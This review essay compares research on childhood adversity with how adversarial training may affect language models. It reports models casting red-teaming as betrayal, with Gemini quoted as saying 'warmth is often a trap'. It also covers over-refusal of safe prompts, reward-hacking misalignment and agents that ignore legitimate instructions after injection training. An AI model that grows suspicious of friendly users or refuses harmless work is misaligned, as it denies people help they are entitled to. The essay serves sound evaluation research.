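Some models describe themselves as suspicious and blame red-teaming for it. Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes the Couch*, gave ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini the role of psychotherapy clients, which Claude repeatedly declined. The researchers asked common therapy questions about early experiences, relationships and failure, without suggesting that training had been painful. The models described pre-training as a chaotic childhood, reinforcement learning as punishment and safety testing as betrayal. Gemini wrote of red-teaming, "I learned that warmth is often a trap", and added that it now analyses why people ask their questions. Taken literally, Gemini's account describes a distorted prior.

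The researchers ran 525 further sessions to see how stable these stories were, and counted eleven themes in the replies, including punishment, vigilance and fear of replacement. Starting a new conversation for every question made little difference to the overall count. Telling the models mid-conversation that their account was wrong did not detectably reduce the count either.

Instructions about wording had a larger effect. When the researchers banned technical terms for training, the share of replies using them fell from 17.1% to 1.1%, but paraphrases of the same ideas remained about as common. When they told the models to write about themselves in the third person and without emotion, shame disappeared from the replies, but 60% still mentioned training. The instructions changed the framing more than the content, though the ban on technical terms clearly reduced the number of themes.

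The interviewer's manner mattered even more. At the end of some sessions, the models completed a standard anxiety questionnaire, scored from 0 to 21.

| Interviewer's style | Average anxiety score |
|---|---|
| Warm and supportive | 13.1 |
| Cognitive therapy, restating each answer | 14.0 |
| Neutral interview | 0.04 |
| Declining emotional involvement | 0.00 |

In people, a score of 10 or more indicates at least moderate anxiety. The models' scores moved from this range to zero with the interviewer's tone, while their weights stayed the same, so the scores can't measure a fixed effect of training. The models also recognised the questionnaire in every session, so they could have matched their answers to the role.

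Khadangi and colleagues conclude that the models consistently describe themselves in terms of training, evaluation and constraint, and they don't claim that the models suffer. The pattern may well be real, but it doesn't show how training affected the models. Language models learn from large amounts of text about how developers train them, as well as from memoirs and therapy transcripts. A model asked about its childhood could combine these kinds of text without any access to its own history.

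Some of the results fit this explanation well. The three companies' models produced very similar mixtures of themes, as one would expect if they drew on the same public writing, although similar training methods could also explain this. One of Gemini's "specific" memories was of a costly, widely reported mistake about the James Webb telescope. The researchers argue that role-play can't explain everything, because the themes also appeared in a performance review without a therapist. But a performance review also asks about evaluation and limitations, and the researchers marked none of the ten tests in their summary as inconsistent with role-play.

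Claude's refusal is no better as evidence, because developers can train a model to decline such questions. It doesn't show that safety training left Claude's expectations unchanged. Self-descriptions can also fail to predict behaviour. In the reward-hacking experiments, a model trained to describe cheating favourably still became more misaligned when it learned to cheat.

A better test would be to ask one model the same questions before and after adversarial training. Khadangi and colleagues propose comparing models at different stages of training, which would show when the stories first appear. Researchers would then need to check the stories against the model's behaviour. If Gemini had learned that warmth is a trap, it should refuse more harmless requests from friendly users than from curt ones, and the difference should be smaller in a copy that had never been red-teamed.

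## Childhood adversity: the deficit and adaptation accounts

Psychologists have long disagreed about how a hard childhood affects a person's abilities. According to the *deficit account*, chronic stress and deprivation harm the developing brain and leave lasting weaknesses in thinking and self-control. According to the *adaptation account*, children develop skills suited to the harsh or unstable places they grow up in, which standard tests miss. Both sides accept that people who faced adversity score lower on these tests on average. They disagree about how much adversity also improves some abilities, and the evidence for such improvements is so far much thinner than the evidence for lower scores.

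### Evidence of harm

Low scores alone don't show that adversity caused harm, because families in which children suffer abuse or neglect often differ from others in income, health and genes. Researchers can't assign children to harsh treatment, but those running the Bucharest Early Intervention Project chose at random which of 136 young children in Romanian institutions would move to foster families. Nelson, Zeanah and colleagues reported in 2007 that, at age four and a half, the children assigned to foster care had an average IQ of 81, compared with 73 for those assigned to stay. Local children who had never lived in an institution averaged 109.

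Because the children who moved were chosen at random, the eight-point difference is strong evidence that life in the institutions held back development. The much larger gap with local children is harder to interpret, since the two groups may have differed from birth. Children who moved earlier also gained more, but their age at the move wasn't randomly assigned.

These children mainly experienced *deprivation*, the lack of care and stimulation a child normally gets. Psychologists often distinguish it from *threat*, which is direct exposure to harm such as abuse and violence. *A systematic review of stress-adapted skills and hidden talents in individuals* (Porter and Handley, 2025) lists neglect and poverty as forms of deprivation.

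Deprivation seems to affect thinking more than threat does. HealthDay's *Child Maltreatment, Particularly Neglect, Tied to Cognitive Deficits* (2024) describes a study of 1,179 people that used both court records and self-reports. Neglect in particular was associated with later cognitive deficits. *The Impact of adverse childhood experiences on cognitive control across the lifespan* (Rahapsari and Levita, 2025) pooled prospective studies, which record adversity first and test people later. People with adverse childhoods scored about a third of a standard deviation lower on inhibitory control, the ability to override an impulse or habit. Deprivation was more strongly linked than threat to poor cognitive flexibility, or difficulty switching between tasks or rules.

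Wong, Zhang and colleagues pooled 17 studies of 19,357 young adults. Dolan (2026), in *Childhood trauma is linked to lower cognitive flexibility in young adults*, reports that people who had experienced maltreatment did slightly worse on cognitive flexibility and inhibitory control. Their working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and use it, was no worse than other people's. Wong and colleagues think both accounts help explain this pattern. They suggest that stress damaged some abilities, while working memory was preserved because it helps people keep track of danger.

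The lower scores fit the deficit account well, but the intact working memory is weak evidence of adaptation because stress could damage some abilities more than others. Most of the 17 studies also tested people only once and relied on their memories of childhood.

Studies that follow people over time avoid the problem of faulty memories. *Childhood Maltreatment and Cognitive Functioning From Young Adulthood to Late Midlife* (Maxfield, Courtney and colleagues, 2025) followed people who had been maltreated as children. Hedrih (2025), in *Childhood maltreatment linked to poorer cognitive performance in young adulthood*, reports that these people scored lower on general intelligence, visual reasoning, processing speed and switching between rules, and still did in later midlife.

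It can be uncertain whether adversity caused a child's cognitive deficits. *The Origins of Cognitive Deficits in Victimized Children* used two groups that researchers had followed from birth, 2,232 people in Britain and 1,037 in New Zealand. Those who experienced violence as children had cognitive deficits, but most of the gap came from weaknesses that predated the violence and from other genetic and family risks. The case that adversity itself causes cognitive harm is therefore stronger for severe deprivation than for violence.

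### The adaptation account

In *The Hidden Talents Framework*, Ellis, Abrams and colleagues (2023) use the term *hidden talents* for skills that stay intact, or even improve, in children who grow up in harsh conditions. They argue that because almost half of children in hunter-gatherer societies die before adulthood, natural selection should have favoured children who could adjust to danger. A trait is "adaptive" in this sense if it helped people survive and reproduce in the past, though it may still be harmful or unpleasant. Constant vigilance, for example, could have been worth having in a dangerous place even if it made mental illness more likely.

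Porter and Handley list the four assumptions behind this approach:

1. Adaptation improves the fit between people and their surroundings, whether those are supportive or harsh.
2. Different kinds of adversity shape abilities in different ways.
3. People perform best when the test conditions match their experience.
4. People can use skills from harsh settings to succeed in mainstream ones.

Supporters of the adaptation account present it as an addition to the deficit account. Ellis and colleagues call deficits "well-established" but "only part of the story". They argue that looking only for deficits encourages teachers and others to expect little of children who have faced adversity. *The Hidden Talents Approach* (2020), also by supporters, acknowledges that many of its assumptions still need testing.

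A hidden talent is supposed to develop because of adversity, whereas *resilience* usually means doing well in spite of it. Researchers tend to judge resilience by ordinary standards, such as school results and steady work, and to explain it by protective factors, such as a supportive caregiver. A girl from a violent home who gets good grades is resilient. She also has a hidden talent if living there taught her to tell sooner than her classmates that an argument is about to turn violent.

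Ellis and colleagues also separate skills from biases. They imagine two people judging the emotions in 20 faces. Liam gets 90% right and Charlotte gets 50%. In seven of the faces, Charlotte sees a negative emotion that isn't there. Her habit might keep her safer than Liam in a dangerous neighbourhood, but it is a bias, and Ellis and colleagues count only skills as hidden talents.

One weakness of the adaptation account is that evolutionary reasoning can often support opposite predictions. *How does adversity relate to performance across different abilities within individuals?* (Young, Vermeent and colleagues, 2024), which itself takes the adaptation approach, gives the example of inhibition. An unpredictable childhood might weaken inhibition, because a child who concentrates on one goal could miss a brief opportunity or a sudden threat. But it might also strengthen inhibition, because a child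 who reacted to every opportunity and threat would never finish anything. An adaptive explanation is therefore worth little if researchers think of it only after seeing the results, which is another reason to be cautious about the adaptive explanation for working memory.

### Recognising anger

Some of the earliest evidence for the adaptation account comes from Pollak's studies of how children read faces, which Porter and Handley summarise. In one study, children with hostile parents recognised anger sooner than other children, but needed more visual information to recognise sadness. In another, physically abused children could detect anger from minimal cues. Detecting anger early looks like a skill an abused child would need, and the advantage is specific to the emotion that signals danger.

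In a study of preschoolers, physically abused children were more likely to see neutral faces as angry, while neglected children tended to see them as sad. Neglected children were also worse at identifying emotions than both abused children and children who had not been maltreated. These results support the assumption that different kinds of adversity have different effects. But seeing anger in a neutral face is a mistake. A child who is quick to see anger may be good at detecting it, or may just need less evidence to decide that someone is angry.

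Other research suggests that this sensitivity has a drawback. Adults who were abused as children noticed subtle anger sooner than other adults, but tended to avoid looking at happy faces.

### Switching tasks under uncertainty

Mittal, Griskevicius and colleagues (2015), in *Cognitive Adaptations to Stressful Environments*, predicted that an unpredictable childhood would weaken inhibition but improve shifting, their term for switching efficiently between tasks. They expected these effects mainly when people felt uncertain, partly because rats raised with little maternal care learn some things better than other rats, but only in stressful tests.

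In their first experiment, 103 students and members of the public rated statements about their early childhood, such as "things were often chaotic in my house". Some read an article about a worsening economy, made to look as if it came from the *New York Times*, while the rest read about someone searching for lost keys. In the inhibition task, participants had to ignore a flash on one side of the screen to catch an arrow that appeared briefly on the other. In the shifting task, a cue word told them to sort a figure by either its colour or its shape, and the researchers calculated

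switch cost = average time when the rule changed − average time when it stayed the same

The average switch cost was about 43 milliseconds. Among people who had read about the economy, those with more unpredictable childhoods had lower switch costs and were just as accurate (standardised coefficient −0.31, p = 0.026). They were also worse at inhibition (−0.29, p = 0.042). Among those who had read about the lost keys, childhood unpredictability was not significantly related to either ability. Childhood poverty did not show the same pattern.

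This experiment is weak evidence by itself. The researchers analysed results from 75 people before recruiting another 28, which makes a false positive more likely. Most participants also had fairly stable childhoods, with an average unpredictability score of 2.02 on a scale from 1 to 7. The later experiments strengthen the evidence. In the last one, Mittal and colleagues found the same shifting advantage in disadvantaged adults whose childhoods other researchers had recorded as they grew up. The Psychologist reports that combining all four studies strongly confirmed the effect.

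A larger study supports the role of uncertainty, but not the full pattern. In *From Adversity To Advantage*, Sigsworth, Katus and colleagues (2026) showed 435 British adults a slideshow about either a failing economy or the beauty of nature. People with more uncertain childhoods responded faster in a task-switching test after the economic slideshow (correlation with response time −0.30), but there was almost no relation after the nature slideshow (−0.06). But the researchers used average response times over the whole test instead of the extra time people took when the task changed, so these people may have been faster in general and no better at switching.

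They also responded slightly faster in the inhibition test, where Mittal and colleagues had found worse performance. But the test required people to press a key for arrows of one colour and hold back for another, and response speed doesn't show how well they held back.

Such an advantage could come from ordinary practice. *Adaptive habits* suggests that people who grow up with unpredictability repeatedly practise certain mental skills and so find them easier to use later. The benefit would still be real, but it wouldn't require a special evolved response to adversity.

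In the pooled results from Wong and colleagues, people who had suffered maltreatment were worse at switching. This suggests that any advantage under uncertainty is limited to particular conditions. The results don't rule out such an advantage, because maltreatment is not the same as unpredictability and ordinary tests don't try to make people feel uncertain.

### Tests with familiar material

Adaptation researchers also expect people to do better when a test uses material that matters in their lives. Young, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden talents in context*, gave 618 adolescents tests of working memory and attention shifting, each in an abstract version and a realistic one. Adolescents who had experienced more violence and poverty did worse than their peers on the abstract working-memory test, but almost as well on the realistic one. The realistic version made no such difference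 in attention shifting.

Most of the gap disappeared on the realistic test, but these adolescents showed no advantage. This suggests that an abstract test can underestimate what they can do, which matters for schools even if adversity has not improved any skill.

Familiar material sometimes lowers test scores instead of raising them. *Math items about real-world content lower test-scores of students* reports this effect for students from poor families. Young, Vermeent and colleagues describe similar results with questions about money, food and social relations, which researchers had thought especially relevant to these students.

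Frankenhuis, de Vries and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden talents in harsh conditions*, tested the more specific prediction that people who have experienced more violence are better at learning who would win a fight. They registered their prediction and analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Their participants were 100 Dutch students and 99 adults recruited through organisations that help people with problems such as debt and homelessness.

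Participants saw pairs of men's faces and learned that A dominates B, B dominates C, C dominates D, and D dominates E. They repeated the four pairs until they had recalled them all correctly twice in a row. Then they had to work out who would win between B and D, a pair they had not seen. Another version of the task used different faces, ranked by age.

People who had experienced more violence in childhood needed more rounds to learn the pairs, and the dominance version gave them no special advantage. By contrast, people currently living in more violent neighbourhoods took longer to learn the ages (correlation 0.22) but not the dominance ranking (0.02), and people who had recently been in fights learned the dominance ranking slightly faster (−0.12). No measure of violence predicted how well people worked out the unseen pair.

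The evidence for that last advantage is weak, because it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048) and few participants had fought recently. Even if the advantage is real, it doesn't support the idea that childhood adversity builds a lasting skill. Frankenhuis and colleagues suggest that people living with violence now may find dominance more relevant and pay more attention to it.

*Modality Matters* (Paone, Davis and Cohen, 2026), a study in Naples, found a larger advantage in children. The researchers, who had also registered their predictions beforehand, tested 357 children of primary-school age. Some lived in Scampia, a neighbourhood with 46% unemployment and a long history of organised crime, and the others lived in Pozzuoli, a more prosperous town nearby. The children had to recall sequences of digits, positions or unfamiliar faces, in the original order or in reverse.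 The table shows the average length of the longest sequence they recalled correctly.

| Task | Pozzuoli | Scampia |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, original order | 4.36 | 4.39 |
| Digits, reverse order | 2.88 | 3.01 |
| Positions, original order | 4.30 | 4.29 |
| Positions, reverse order | 3.70 | 3.54 |
| Faces, original order | 5.27 | 6.11 |
| Faces, reverse order | 4.48 | 4.94 |

Only the differences for faces were statistically significant. Adjusted for age and sex, they were about as large as the improvement that came with 1.7 extra years of age for the original order and 0.9 years for the reverse order. The results contradict a simple deficit account, as well as the researchers' prediction that Scampia's children would do worse with digits and positions.

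It is less clear that adversity caused the advantage. The study compared only two places, so another difference between them could explain it, such as how much time children spend with neighbours and relatives. Children in Scampia did not report significantly more stress, and reported stress did not predict memory. Paone and colleagues argue that the questionnaire missed the stresses that matter in Scampia, because they couldn't safely ask about violence or drugs. One researcher tested every child and knew where each one lived. The faces were of children with neutral or positive expressions, so the results show better memory for people, not for threats in particular.

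### The review of 45 studies

Porter and Handley's review is the broadest survey of hidden talents, but it can't show how common these talents are. The reviewers searched for studies that used the terms "hidden talents", "stress-adapted skills" or "stress-adapted advantages", which researchers who found only deficits would have little reason to use. They also excluded some studies for framing their questions in terms of deficits. They found 26 studies that met their criteria through these searches and another 19 by following citations.

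They also defined success broadly. A study could count if people who had faced adversity did better than others. It could also count without such a comparison, if some people who had faced adversity showed a skill that seemed useful in their surroundings. The review also includes findings that don't fit Ellis and colleagues' definition of a skill, such as poor children's preference for immediate rewards and abused children's tendency to see neutral faces as angry.

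In Nigeria, adolescents living in institutions or foster homes did better on working-memory tasks than adolescents still in their parents' care. This contrasts with the low IQ scores in Bucharest, although the Nigerian study did not assign children at random and measured a narrower ability.

Several studies found no advantage where the adaptation account might predict one. People who had experienced more violence were no better at predicting whether a conflict would turn into a fight. Adults who had harsh parents were slightly better at detecting lies, but those from violent neighbourhoods were not. Children who faced threats at home processed information more slowly and were no better at inhibition, shifting attention or mentally rotating objects. Because the search favoured positive results, these findings of no advantage deserve more weight than they would in a neutral sample.

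Of the 45 studies, 43 tested people at only one point in time, so they can't show whether adversity improved an ability or whether people already differed before it began. Studying one promising ability at a time also makes it easy to miss the wider pattern, so Young and colleagues propose measuring many abilities in the same people and classifying each ability as reduced, intact or enhanced. An ability counts as intact only if its relation to adversity is too small to matter in practice. A statistically nonsignificant difference, like those for digits and positions in Naples, is not enough.

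## Separating ability from caution in people, and the comparison with models

Most studies of childhood adversity score people on how quickly or accurately they respond. But a child may be slow because she takes in information slowly, or because she wants to be sure before she answers. The drift diffusion model separates these causes by using speed and accuracy together. Psychologists applying it to adversity have mostly found a general slowing, with little sign of damage to particular abilities such as inhibition. Their method is useful for testing language models, but their results are poor evidence about how adversarial training affects those models.

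### The drift diffusion model

The model describes quick choices between two answers, such as whether an arrow points left or right. Evidence starts between two boundaries, one for each answer, and the person gives the answer whose boundary it reaches first. The evidence moves towards the correct boundary at an average speed v, called the drift rate, but noise also pushes it back and forth, so it sometimes reaches the wrong one first. The distance between the boundaries, a, represents caution. When they are further apart, decisions take longer but noise causes fewer mistakes. A separate number represents the time needed to see the stimulus and press a key.

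If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the evidence starts exactly halfway, then

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−av))

mean decision time = (a / 2v) · tanh(av / 2)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. (*Collective Decision-Making in Ideal Networks* (2014) gives both formulas in a slightly different notation.) The table applies them to four invented children.

| Child | Drift rate v | Caution a | Correct answers | Mean decision time |
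|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2.0 | 1.5 | 95% | 0.34 s |
| Ben | 2.0 | 1.8 | 97% | 0.43 s |
| Cleo | 1.4 | 1.5 | 89% | 0.42 s |
| Dan | 1.4 | 2.14 | 95% | 0.69 s |

Ben and Cleo are slower than Ana by almost the same amount. Ben takes in information as fast as Ana but is more careful, while Cleo takes it in more slowly and makes twice as many mistakes. A test that records only speed would make Ben and Cleo look equally impaired. Dan has the same drift rate (v) as Cleo but is more cautious. He matches Ana's accuracy but needs twice as long, because decision time at a fixed accuracy is proportional to 1/v².

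Researchers fit the model to the whole spread of a person's response times. Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, explain that a lower drift rate typically delays a person's slowest responses about four times as much as the fastest ones, while wider boundaries delay them only about twice as much. They could account for the effect of harder stimuli by changing only the drift rate, and the effect of instructions to be fast or accurate by changing only the boundaries. This is good evidence that drift rate and boundary width measure different things.

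Caution in this sense means wanting more evidence before giving *either* answer, as Ben does, whereas a language model that over-refuses favours one answer. The diffusion model represents that kind of preference in two other ways. Evidence may start accumulating from a point nearer to one boundary, or the person may shift the drift criterion, the point at which evidence counts as neutral. Ratcliff and McKoon note that the drift criterion works exactly like the criterion in signal detection theory.

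A child who sees anger in neutral faces might expect anger before looking, which would put the starting point closer to "angry", or might treat a neutral expression as weak evidence of anger, which would shift the drift criterion. Changing the starting point strongly affects both the fastest and the slowest responses, while changing the drift criterion mainly affects the slowest. Researchers could therefore use response times to tell which kind of distorted prior a child has.

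Sensitivity (d′) doesn't separate ability from caution in the diffusion model's sense either. Ana and Ben have the same drift rate, but if each child is equally accurate on both answers, Ana's d′ is about 3.3 and Ben's is about 3.9, only because Ben waits for more evidence.

### General speed and specific abilities

Vermeent, Young and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive deficits and enhancements in youth from adverse conditions*, applied the model to 9- and 10-year-olds in the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study, a large American project that follows children into adulthood. The children took four tests, covering processing speed, inhibition, attention shifting and mental rotation. The researchers then split each child's drift rate on each test into two parts:

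drift rate on test i = wᵢ · (general speed) + (part specific to test i)

The general part is what the four tests share, and wᵢ is how strongly test i depends on it. The researchers used one part of the sample to choose the details of this second step and then tested it on the rest, which reduces the risk of mistaking noise for a pattern.

Children who had faced more threat at home had lower general speed and tended to be more cautious on all the tests. The parts of their speed specific to each test were largely intact. Material deprivation was not related to general speed. A conference abstract, also titled *Cognitive deficits and enhancements in youth from adverse conditions*, reports a sample of about 10,500 and links both threat and deprivation to greater caution. The abstract of the journal article mentions only threat.

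Inhibition is "intact" here only in the sense that the child's inhibition score is low for the same reason as the other scores, which is low general speed. The child will still do worse on an inhibition test, and a teacher will still see the child fall behind, but training in inhibition would probably not address the cause. With only one test per ability, the specific part of a score also mixes the ability with quirks of the test, such as how familiar its pictures are.

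A second set of studies looked more closely at inhibition. In the flanker task, a person sees five arrows and reports the direction of the middle one. On half the trials the outer arrows point the other way. People from harsh backgrounds tend to be slower on this task, and psychologists usually conclude that they have trouble ignoring distractions. Vermeent, Young and colleagues tested this conclusion in three online studies of 1,560 young adults, reported in *Childhood adversity is not associated with lowered inhibition, but slower perceptual processing*.

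They used a version of the diffusion model in which attention works like a spotlight that starts wide and narrows onto the middle arrow. Each arrow supplies evidence of strength p, weighted by its share of attention. If the middle arrow gets 40% of the attention at first and the outer arrows point the other way, the drift rate starts at 0.4p − 0.6p = −0.2p, towards the wrong answer. When the middle arrow's share has grown to 90%, the drift rate is 0.8p. If all the arrows agree, the drift rate is p throughout. A person who narrows the spotlight slowly therefore has trouble only when the arrows conflict, whereas a person with a low p is slow on every trial.

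Violence and unpredictability in childhood were not related to how much the outer arrows interfered, but both were related to a lower p, although not consistently across the three studies. Earlier findings of poor inhibition after adversity, including the deficit of a third of a standard deviation that Rahapsari and Levita reported, may therefore partly reflect slower perception. The studies relied on adults' own reports of their childhoods, and the flanker task is only one measure of inhibition.

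Vermeent, Schubert and Frankenhuis (2025) avoided relying on a single test in *Adversity Is Associated With Lower General Processing Speed Rather Than Executive Functioning*. They gave 1,061 members of a Dutch survey panel one test of basic speed, two of inhibition and three of attention shifting. People who had faced more threat as adults had lower general processing speed. After the researchers accounted for this, threat was not related to inhibition or attention shifting.

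Threat and deprivation in childhood were also related to lower general speed and to lower drift rates specific to single tests. The researchers attributed the test-specific association to features of the individual tests, because it didn't appear across all the tests of one ability. They had not registered these childhood analyses in advance, so the results are less certain than those for adulthood. Drift rates were also lower in sessions where people felt more anxious than average, so some of what looks like a lasting trait could be a person's state on the day.

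Findings differ on which kind of adversity matters. Zhang, Weigard and colleagues (2026), in *Childhood Material Hardship Linked to Adolescent Neurocognition*, used caregivers' reports of hardship, such as eviction or unpaid heating bills, collected when the children were 1, 3, 5 and 9 years old. At about 15, 187 of these children judged whether faces were male or female. Those with more hardship had lower drift rates, even after the researchers adjusted for violence and social deprivation. In the ABCD study, threat mattered but deprivation did not. Repeated reports may capture long-term hardship better than a single survey, but this sample was small and the children took only one test, so their drift rates mix general speed with skill at judging faces.

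Hardship was not related to average speed or accuracy in that study. A lower drift rate should make people slower, less accurate or both, so any differences in speed and accuracy were presumably each too small to detect. The diffusion model can reveal impairments that ordinary scores miss, as well as rule out apparent ones.

The evidence for greater caution is weaker than the evidence for slower processing. *Childhood Adversity and Dimensional Variations in Adult Sustained Attention* (Vogel, Esterman and colleagues, 2020) tested 5,973 adults, who pressed a key for photographs of cities and held back for the one in ten that showed mountains. People with more childhood adversity had a slightly lower d′ (a correlation of −0.08, which explains less than 1% of the variation). Their criterion did not differ reliably, and any tendency was towards pressing the key more readily. This doesn't contradict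 the ABCD result, because a criterion measures preference for one response, not how much evidence a person waits for. But it doesn't support the idea that adversity makes people hold back in general.

None of these studies assigned adversity at random, so the slowing could come partly from genes or from other features of the family.

In work published in October 2025, Young and colleagues approached the same problem differently, using data from a long-running American study of child development to compare ten abilities within the same people. This comparison helps distinguish a weakness in one ability from poor performance overall, and it shows which abilities have held up when a person's other scores are low. They applied their criteria for reduced, intact and enhanced performance to every ability, without predicting which ones adversity would improve.

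Comparing a person's abilities with each other doesn't show whether adversity improved any of them. Suppose adversity lowers an otherwise average person's mean score by half a standard deviation, but their score on one test by only a fifth of a standard deviation. The ability tested is a relative strength, but the person is still below average on it. Knowing about that strength may be useful to a teacher.

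In his 2025 dissertation, *Executive functioning in adverse environments*, Vermeent concludes that general speed accounts for most of the link between adversity and drift rates, with little or no evidence of a link to specific abilities. He also found that people with more adversity sometimes use different strategies. These findings narrow the deficit account more than they support the adaptation account. An intact skill does not necessarily mean that adversity improved it, and the diffusion-model studies tested few of the situations where hidden talents are supposed to appear.

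### Using the method on language models

Researchers could follow the same order with models, first asking what has changed across all of a model's tests and then what has changed on particular ones. For example, one shared cause, such as shorter reasoning, could produce all the losses in mathematics and science after DirectRefusal training, even though they look separate. Separating general changes from specific ones would require many trained copies and at least two tests of each ability, as Vermeent recommends for people.

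The diffusion model itself doesn't transfer. Ratcliff and McKoon restrict it to single-stage decisions that take less than about a second and a half, and they exclude reasoning tasks. A reasoning model that writes thousands of words before it answers is far outside this range.

An evaluator could use a simpler version of the idea by capping the model's reasoning at several lengths and plotting accuracy against length, before and after adversarial training. If the trained model has lost ability, it should do worse than the original at every length. If it only stops sooner, the two should do equally well when they reason for the same length. The second result would resemble narrower boundaries with an unchanged drift rate.

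Adaptation researchers also compare settings that match a person's experience with settings that don't, and the same comparison would be useful for models. For a software agent trained on prompt injections, a matched setting is a web page that may contain hostile instructions, and an unmatched one is a colleague's note that the agent should follow. In each setting, the evaluator would need to measure how well the agent tells hostile instructions from legitimate ones, how readily it ignores instructions, and how well it does the rest of the task.

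An agent with specialised competence would get better at telling the instructions apart on the web page and would handle the note as well as before. An agent with a distorted prior would start to ignore the note. An agent that understood the note and tried to follow it, but did so badly, would probably have a general impairment. Most published injection tests cover only the matched setting, so they can't distinguish these cases.

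### Where the comparison breaks down

Psychologists can't assign children to violent homes, so they need statistical models and long follow-up studies. A developer can copy a model, train one copy on attacks and the other on ordinary requests, and keep everything else the same. If training on attacks does damage, the developer can return to the saved original and try different data. An analogy with children adds nothing to the evidence when such an experiment is possible, and it can't replace the experiment when developers haven't run it, as with most deployed models.

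Developers also control what else the model learns from. Adversarial training usually adds hostile examples to ordinary ones, so it resembles threat more than neglect, which deprives a child of ordinary experience. But a frightened child has no equivalent of a retain set, the ordinary data developers include to preserve a model's existing abilities. Ordinary data can matter more than the kind of opponent, as it did for conversational ability in the Self-RedTeam experiments.

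The evolutionary theory behind the adaptation account doesn't apply to language models, which have no inherited readiness to adjust to danger. Training changes a model's weights to lower a loss or raise a reward, and any skill it gains against attacks comes from training on those attacks. A model that becomes good at spotting injections is therefore no evidence for hidden talents in people. The evidence for those talents is thin, but that is no reason to doubt that a model can gain a narrow skill.

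The timing also differs, because childhood adversity affects a brain that is still developing, whereas adversarial training mostly happens after a model has learned language and much else.

### Early deprivation in neural networks

Experiments on image classifiers have directly tested whether timing matters. In animals, a *critical period* is a time early in life when a temporary problem with the senses causes permanent harm. A kitten with one eye covered during this period may never see properly with that eye. Biologists usually explain critical periods by chemical changes that make the brain less flexible with age, and artificial networks have no such chemistry.

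Achille, Rovere and Soatto nevertheless found something similar in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2017). They trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs blurred by shrinking each from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging it again. After a set number of epochs (passes through the training images), they switched to sharp images and trained for 160 more. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up, and its final error rate was up to three times the normal rate. Forty epochs of blur did the most harm when they began around epoch 30, and little or none when they began much later.

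The kind of deficit mattered as much as the timing:

| What the network received early in training | Lasting effect |
|---|---|
| Blurred images | Large loss of accuracy |
| Random noise instead of images | Smaller loss |
| Upside-down images | Almost none |
| Randomly permuted labels | Almost none |

Noise did less damage than blur, even though it contains no information about the images. Achille and colleagues explain that the network learns nothing from noise, but learns from blur that images have no fine detail. Similarly, rearing cats in complete darkness can prolong the critical period and do less harm than depriving them of normal sight in the light. If this explanation is right, the lasting damage came from learning something false about the world, which is closer to a distorted prior than to simple deprivation.

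The critical period appeared both when the researchers reduced the size of the training steps by 3% every epoch and when they kept it constant. The constant steps matter because the shrinking ones were only 16% of their original size by epoch 60, so the network might just have been learning too slowly to recover. The critical period also appeared in networks of other designs.

The researchers measured the network's Fisher information, which is how much small changes to the weights would alter its output. It rose quickly early in training and then fell, and the network was most vulnerable to blur when this measure was high. The network relied mainly on its middle layers when trained on normal images, but with long-lasting blur it came to rely on the later ones, and the middle layers stayed underdeveloped after the images became sharp.

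Later work found a simpler cause that could produce the same pattern. In *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022), a network received two inputs, one of them blurred for a short time at the start. Many of its units then used only the input that had been good from the beginning. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, reproduced this competition in networks simple enough to analyse with equations. Two pathways, A and B, both learn to supply a feature of strength S. The last layer of pathway A grows at a rate proportional to

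q^(D−1) · (S − K_A − K_B)

where q is the strength of the pathway's earlier layers, D is its number of layers, and K_A and K_B are what the two pathways already supply. If B is blocked at the start, A learns the whole feature. The bracket is then zero, so B has nothing left to learn when the block ends. A block late in training changes almost nothing, because both pathways have already learned their shares. The effect is stronger in deeper networks, where q has a higher power and a small lead grows faster.

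In this simple model, the whole network still gives the right output because pathway A does the work of both pathways. An early deficit can therefore change how a network does a task without lowering its performance. Early training can also lower performance. In another kind of linear network that Kleinman and colleagues studied, training on one task first could damage learning on the next if fragile features from the first task explained the new data well enough that further training did little to replace them.

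These are the closest direct tests of early deprivation in artificial networks, but the networks are small, none is a language model, and blur removes information, whereas adversarial training adds hostile examples. Achille and colleagues also say they don't mean to present such networks as models of the brain, so the likeness to kittens is not evidence that children and networks are harmed for the same reason.

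The results suggest that attacks added after pre-training should do less lasting damage than the same attacks at the start. This is only partly reassuring because the image networks had further training on normal images after the deficit, whereas a language model may be released soon after its last round of attacks. Over-refusal may also be easier to reverse than damage to reasoning. Permuted labels left the network's features usable and changed only the answers attached to them. Refusals seem similarly shallow in some models, since ten examples were enough to make s1.1-7B refuse about half of XSTest's safe prompts.

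Researchers could test both ideas by giving copies of a small language model the same attacks at different stages of pre-training, followed by the same ordinary text. They could then measure reasoning and over-refusal separately. Li, Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 4chan data, but they gave all their models the same amount of clean text, so they didn't test what happens when bad data temporarily replace good data.
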